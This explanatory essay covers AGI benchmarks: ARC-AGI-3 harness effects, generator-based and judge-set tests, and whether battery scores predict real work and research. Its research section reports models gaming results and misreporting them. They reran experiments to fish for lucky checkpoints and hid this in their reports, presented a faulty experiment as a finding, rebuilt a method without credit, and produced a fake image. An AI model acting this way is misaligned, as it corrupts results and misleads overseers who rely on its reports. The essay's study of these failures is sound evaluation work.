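A harness can contain human ideas about how to play. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. The researchers reran the games it did badly on and kept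 the better result, so this score isn't comparable with one from a single attempt. A reader can't tell how much of such a score is due to the model and how much to the people who designed the harness.

This objection is much weaker against Astra's adapter, which preserves the model's own reasoning and contains no strategies for the games. 吴 fairly describes 62.7% as closer to the ability of a single model and 99.9% as closer to that of a complete, specially optimised system. But the human players also remembered their earlier thinking at each move, so the adapter is the better basis for comparing Astra with people. It is also better for predicting what a customer who uses the same settings will get. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies and for testing whether a model can manage its own memory.

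Many reports exaggerated progress by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still enormous.

The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. In the December 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%, but its score in ARC Prize's list, which doesn't specify the harness, is 97.72%, below GPT-6.2 Astra's. The test is saturated when models use adapters, but it still separates the best models when they don't.

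### Why passing does not prove AGI

ARC Prize wrote that it had made clear at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It considers Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation. But the games have a narrow format, each action always has the same effect in the same situation, and every level has a fixed goal. Real life is more varied and less predictable, and people often have to decide for themselves what counts as success.

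OpenAI could also have trained Astra on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, since it knew the test's format for more than five months before releasing the model and anyone can generate such games. ARC Prize tries to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but outsiders can't check everything a company has trained its model on. The secret games differ from the public ones, which makes narrow practice less useful, but broader practice at exploring grid games with unknown rules could still help.

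ARC Prize releases a harder test whenever AI passes the last one, which critics could call moving the goalposts. The foundation openly describes its target as a moving one, because the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. Each version is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but passing it can't show that none are left. When Chollet announced o3's result in 2024, he suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That criterion is sensible, but people may fail to find such tasks because they haven't looked hard enough.

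ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. Its designers will have to decide how to score ideas they did not think of themselves, which is harder than counting moves in a game.

### Environments from a generator

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a more automatic test in 2010. A program would generate simple interactive environments at random, and the system would learn from rewards and penalties how to act in each. The next environment would be more complex, with more time allowed, if the system did well, and simpler if it did badly. They called this an "anytime" test because an evaluator can stop it at any point and still have an estimate of the system's ability, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The AGI Society notes that the test can accommodate systems of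 very different ability and speed.

The proposal builds on a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measured intelligence by a system's average success over all computable environments. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that needs 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20. Like the quantities in Chollet's formula, *K* cannot be calculated in general, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe used a computable version that also accounts for running time.

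Such a test would be easy to run and repeat, because the program can produce new environments indefinitely. Although the test is very broad in theory, a randomly generated environment is unlikely to involve language, other people or most of what makes real work difficult. In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm. The two got similar scores, although the people were far more intelligent in general. Chollet's point about new levels of a familiar game also applies here, since a developer who knows the generator could train a system on any number of its environments.

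### Work that a judge invents

In Ng's Turing-AGI Test, a human judge chooses a job that lasts several days and isn't disclosed beforehand. The AI system, or a skilled professional taking the same test, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom, and receives feedback during the work. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng argues that any fixed set of questions measures only a narrow part of intelligence, whereas a judge can try whatever seems likely to expose a weakness.

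One job can test several abilities that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. A call-centre operator has to understand speech, remember their training, deal with annoyed customers and improve after criticism. But a system that can do this job may not be able to do accounting or teaching, so one success would be poor evidence of breadth. Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system would have to do.

Twenty successes would be much better evidence, though still not conclusive. If evaluators chose 20 jobs at random from a list of computer-based occupations and the system did them all well, they could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 14% of the jobs on the list (since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). Such a test would take judges and skilled professionals months. It would also be hard to repeat exactly, because a job is no longer a surprise once developers have heard about it, and a new judge might set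 a harder one.

### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. This resembles Hawkins's out-of-time testing, but the system would have to make a discovery that changed physics.

The 1911 date is well chosen because a system with the information available then would have most of what it needed to develop general relativity, but not the theory itself. Einstein had already published special relativity and predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Evaluators could check the system's theory by using it to calculate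 Mercury's orbit.

Success would be very strong evidence of scientific creativity if nothing written after 1911 had leaked into the training text. Keeping later material out would be difficult, because scanned books often include introductions and notes added years after the original text. The evaluators would also have to limit their hints, since asking a system to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time would give away much of the discovery.

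The test would be expensive, since it requires training a large model from scratch on the relatively small amount of surviving text from before 1911. Other laboratories could repeat it, but it would still cover only one discovery. A model's failure would show very little, because almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have done what Einstein did. A fairer version would use several discoveries of varying difficulty from different fields and periods.

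Open research problems offer a cheaper alternative, because no training text contains their solutions. Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, has now produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It could not have recalled the finished proof from its training data. But developers train models heavily on mathematics, so the proof is evidence of new results in a familiar subject, while Hassabis's test requires a new way of thinking about a subject.

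### What unfamiliar tasks add to a battery

ARC-AGI-3 can separate models that score similarly on older tests. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond, but on ARC-AGI-3 Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.00%, at least 27 points below Astra's score in either harness. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may be part of the reason for this low score, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

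Bayes' rule can illustrate how much a pass should count. In the earlier example with overlapping tests, passing coding, mathematics and science raised the probability that a system was general from 10% to 33%. Suppose a general system has a 90% chance of passing an unfamiliar-task test, and a specialised system that has already passed the other three has a 30% chance. A pass then raises the probability from 33% to 60%. If developers have trained specialised systems on similar tasks and those systems also pass 90% of the time, the probability stays at 33%.

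An unfamiliar-task test is therefore most informative soon after it appears. AI took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, little more than a year on ARC-AGI-2 and, with an adapter, less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Testing each new generation of models requires a steady supply of new kinds of tasks, and people to try them first.

Unfamiliar tasks also can't replace a broad range of tests. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately avoids language and general knowledge, and a person plays each game for only minutes. Astra's result therefore doesn't show whether it could remember a colleague's preferences for a month or notice that a customer was upset. Most of the gaps that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5, including long-term memory and hearing, would need separate tests.

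## Do battery scores predict what a system can do outside the tests?

Psychologists defend intelligence tests partly because the scores predict how people will do at school and at work. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first widely used test in 1905 to find French children who would need extra help in class. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association put the correlation between intelligence scores and school grades at about 0.5. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.31 with performance at work, below the 0.51 that researchers had often quoted.

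Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the scores account for, which here is about 25% for grades and 10% for work. These shares are modest, but the scores can still help an employer choose among hundreds of applicants. A battery cited as evidence of AGI also needs predictive validity, because people use its scores in coding, mathematics and science to draw conclusions about other tasks.

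An evaluator may want to predict which model will be best at a job, or whether any model can do it. Suppose three models score 60%, 80% and 97% on a mathematics test and complete 10%, 25% and 41% of a set of office tasks. The correlation is above 0.99, so the mathematics scores predict very well which model is best at the office tasks. But the model that scores 97% in mathematics still fails to complete most of the office tasks. A claim that a system is an AGI is about what it can do, so test scores that predict only how models rank are not enough to support it.

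### Open problems in mathematics

The evidence that battery scores predict performance outside the tests is most favourable in mathematics. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, whose research-level problems have known answers. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

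Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That means the model made progress on about 9% of them, and it probably solved fewer completely. This is an extraordinary result, but a reader who took 97.6% to be the share of research problems that AI can solve would have expected about ten times as much.

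The two figures also come from different models. OpenAI had not released the model that wrote the manuscripts, so its results don't directly test what Astra's score predicts. The same problem affects other discoveries from that autumn. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis jointly with a mathematician, so that proof doesn't show what a model can do alone. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. FrontierMath doesn't test the ability to shorten proofs, because it marks only the final answer.

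Astra itself solved two of the 68 unsolved Erdős conjectures that Epoch AI set it. OpenAI also wrote at the launch that Astra had helped solve long-open problems before it achieved its Tier 4 score. Psychologists would call this concurrent validity, which means a test agrees with other evidence from about the same time. This agreement is a good reason to think Tier 4 measures real mathematical ability, but the score did not forecast those solutions.

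The trend over a longer period looks more like a successful forecast. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose steeply for more than a year, and AI systems then settled many open problems. But scores on most other tests rose over the same period, so the timing can't show that FrontierMath was a better predictor than, say, Humanity's Last Exam. A stronger study would record the scores of 20 models, give them all the same few hundred open problems and the same budget, and check whether the models with higher scores solved more.

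### Practical work

Astra scored much lower on tests of practical work by AI agents. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. A system can therefore get a near-perfect mathematics score and still fail many other tasks. This doesn't prove that mathematics is a poor predictor of work, because test-writers can make a test as hard as they like.

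Scores on Agents' Last Exam had risen quickly. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports a best result in June of 26.2%, for GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex software, with a pass rate of only 2.6% on the hardest tier. OpenAI may have used different settings for Astra, but the gap between its score and GPT-5.5's is large enough to suggest real progress.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say the test's creators chose its areas of work by their share of the economy or from O*NET, an American list of occupations, and they consider this a mistake. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 areas where they expect the best models to have the most impact, such as chip design, finance and biology. They deliberately left out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking commercial value, but a test that includes unglamorous occupations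 is more useful for judging generality.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx but did badly at software engineering. Two months earlier, Lee had found the same weakness in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. This is a small sign that scores in separate domains can predict something that the overall score doesn't show.

Epoch AI's own work provides a clearer standard than a percentage on a new benchmark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) set the pass mark at work that Epoch AI would accept from an employee. They gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task without human help.

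Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised all of their submissions, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. The remaining requirements may also be the hardest, in which case the models were less than 65% of the way to automating it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but designed a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

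The models did better at clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. This is what one would expect if coding and mathematics tests mainly predict success on similar tasks. However, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models pass lowers their average score, which makes them look worse.

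In November Hong tested six models, and none met the standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A commenter on Hong and colleagues' article pointed out an even larger gap for an older model, GPT-5. It scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale of ten mental abilities, but its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects, was only 1.7%. Of the failures on that index, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or badly formed files. Newer models do better, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes. Still, the GPT-5 figures illustrate that a mid-scale cognitive score may be a poor predictor of whether a client would accept a model's work.

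### Research in AI and science

Research relies heavily on coding, mathematics and science, so a battery of tests in these subjects ought to predict how well a system does research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours on specialised chips, computing time worth thousands of dollars, and had no internet access.

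Sol and Fable 5 had both scored above 80% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the part of the method that followed the task's rules achieved only 15%. Sol's method also seemed to copy earlier techniques.

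Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them. A scientist who did this would be hard to trust, however skilled, and mathematics tests with one correct answer don't show whether a system would do it.

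Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably encountered the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it, and Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt after several poor results. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The comparison is demanding because Owen and Bye chose one successful paper, and most human research projects don't produce a method that good. A human team with the same budget and no internet might also have failed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models couldn't reliably do this kind of research, but weak evidence that they were worse at it than an ordinary researcher.

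*NatureBench* (2026) contains 90 problems from papers in *Nature*-family journals, covering six areas of science, including protein biology and molecular design. An AI agent gets the data but not the original method, and must find its own without searching the web. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, clearly beat the published result on 17.8% of the problems and matched it on 47.8%. In 45.5% of the successes that passed a check for cheating, the agents had turned the scientific problem into the familiar one of predicting labels from examples.

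Scientists use that skill too. But the creators could include only problems with public data and an automatic score, so the agents never had to run a laboratory experiment or decide which question was worth asking. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly objects that most tests of AI research concentrate on narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open test in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

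### Forecasting how long a task a model can finish

To measure how well scores predict performance in general, researchers need scores and outcomes for many models, not just individual successes and failures. Ho and colleagues compared their combined capability score, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes skilled people, and most of its tasks involve software.

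Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability to time horizon and tested its predictions on data they had not used to fit it. They measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared distances from the average).

The combined score predicted models' time horizons with an R² of 0.753, on a scale where guessing the average for every model scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Its squared errors were therefore about a quarter as large as those from guessing the average. When Ho and colleagues used one benchmark at a time, the median R² was 0.62. Some individual benchmarks did better than the combined score, but each of these had results for at most 13 of the models with a time horizon, so the differences may be due to chance.

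This is the best evidence that combining tests improves prediction. An R² of 0.753 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, far higher than the correlation between intelligence scores and job performance. But the comparison makes the AI tests look more predictive than they are. The spread of release dates inflates this correlation, as it does those between benchmarks, whereas an employer usually chooses among people applying at the same time. The benchmarks also include software tasks similar to METR's, so part of the result shows only that performance on some coding tasks predicts performance on others. To test generality, a study would have to check whether the scores predict success in an occupation that the benchmarks leave out.

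METR's measure is becoming harder to use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If evaluators can't measure the outcome well, they can't tell whether a forecast was right.

Marking practical work raises the same problem. The Center for AI Safety found that AI judges can share the limitations of the systems they mark. For example, GPT-5.5 produced a fake image of a three-dimensional design, and a judge could only have noticed by inspecting the project file. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks, the automatic marker agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

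Random errors like these lower the correlation that researchers observe. If *r* is the true correlation between two abilities, and the tests of them have reliabilities *a* and *b* (the shares of the variation in scores that are not random error), the observed correlation is approximately

*r* × √(*ab*).

If a mathematics battery has a reliability of 0.95 and a work test has a reliability of 0.60, their scores would correlate at only about 0.75 even if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated. Some of the apparent gap between test scores and work may therefore come from poor measurement of the work. However, errors that consistently favour AI, such as failing to notice faked images, would make the models look more capable at work than they are.

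### Matching abilities to the demands of a task

A single capability score gives the same prediction for two equally difficult tasks, even if one requires chemistry and the other requires close attention to a long document. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), a method published in *Nature* in 2026, predicts success on each question separately.

The method starts with 18 abilities, including reasoning, attention, metacognition and knowledge of different sciences. For each one, experts wrote a guide to rating how much of it a question demands. A chemistry question might need a lot of scientific knowledge but little reasoning. One of the scales, "volume", represents how long the task would take a person, which is close to METR's measure. The researchers then give a model many rated questions and record how often it succeeds at each level of demand, which produces a profile of its abilities.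 They compare that profile with a new question's demands to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

They report accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. If the method predicted chances of 0.9 and 0.6 for two questions the model got right, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two it got wrong, three of the four pairs would be in the right order and AUROC would be 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5.

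The ADeLe Team tested the method on 15 language models. The table shows five of them, with the average for all 15.

| Model | New questions from tasks already seen | Questions from unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.811 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| Average of 15 models | 0.825 | 0.797 |

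The method was only slightly less accurate when predicting results on tasks that were not used to fit it. This is much closer to what an AGI evaluator needs than a correlation between familiar benchmarks. The study also suggests why ordinary scores are hard to extrapolate. The researchers compared what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what their questions demanded, and found an overlap of 40% at best and 0% for nine of them. A mathematics score that also depends on knowledge and attention is a poor guide to performance on tasks that need a different mix.

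However, AUROC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. If the method predicted a 90% chance of success for every question a model got right and 80% for every question it got wrong, AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though the 80% predictions would be far too optimistic. An employer deciding whether to rely on a system would also need to know how accurate the percentages are.

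The unseen tasks were still benchmark questions, so success at predicting results on them doesn't show that the method could predict how well a system would do a month of accounting work. The models are also old. The ADeLe Team developed this version in March 2025, before the most capable agents existed, and acknowledges that the method needs updating for them. With suitable scales for memory, cooperation and learning on the job, researchers could use the same approach to test whether a profile of abilities predicts success at whole occupations.

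### Do poor results at work show a lack of intelligence?

Defenders of the batteries can reply that a model may fail at work because it lacks context, tools or reliability. A brilliant mathematician would also do badly on the first day in an office without a password or clear instructions. On this view, low scores at work reflect the conditions more than the model's intelligence.

The reply holds for some failures. *NatureBench* attributes 24.4% of failures to too little computing power, which a richer user could fix. The reply is less convincing for the 45.1% in which the agent chose the wrong method, since choosing a method is a large part of scientific thinking.

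Lack of context only partly explains the results at Epoch AI. The models had roughly the context a new employee would have, although they could not ask questions or correct a first draft as an employee could. But Astra already had enough information to see that its experiment was faulty, because more than a fifth of the runs had returned no answer.

Playing a computer game requires little knowledge of any particular workplace. Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that came out nearly ten years ago and that models already know a lot about. Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. Those players are exceptional, so doing worse than them doesn't count against Astra being an AGI, but missing workplace knowledge can't explain the gap.

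People also acquire missing context through experience. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported on a test in which models repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated board game, and found little evidence that they learned from their earlier attempts. Newer models may do better. If they don't, giving a model more information at the start would help with the first task, but the model still wouldn't improve over several months as a human colleague would.

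Reliability is harder to separate from ability. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, counts a business task as solved only if a model succeeds in all five attempts. In Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, Fable 5 led with 57.8%, followed by Opus 4.8 with 50.1%. If every task were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, Fable 5 would succeed on about 90% of single attempts (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), which would mean it could do every task but made occasional mistakes. A model that always solved some tasks and never solved the others could also score 57.8%, and its failures would show a lack of ability. Fable 5's lead of nearly eight points over the older Opus 4.8 suggests that capability still matters, although Toloka concludes that it was never the bottleneck.

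How much the reply helps depends on what someone wants to infer from the scores. If intelligence is the efficient learning of new skills, as Chollet argues, a failure caused by a missing password is not evidence about a system's intelligence. If AGI means being able to do the work, as in OpenAI's charter, frequent mistakes count against a system whatever their cause. A company that buys a model because of its mathematics score will be disappointed if its work isn't good enough, even if the model is intelligent.

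Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI examined benchmarks of economically valuable work in February 2026. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, they expected progress on these benchmarks to go with greater economic usefulness, but considered the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. Evaluators could investigate the difference by giving a model the same job twice, once with a single attempt and no help, and once with a manager who answers its questions and returns faulty work, as they would for a new employee. If the model then needed no more help than the employee to reach the same standard, its result on the single attempt would have been mostly due to the conditions.
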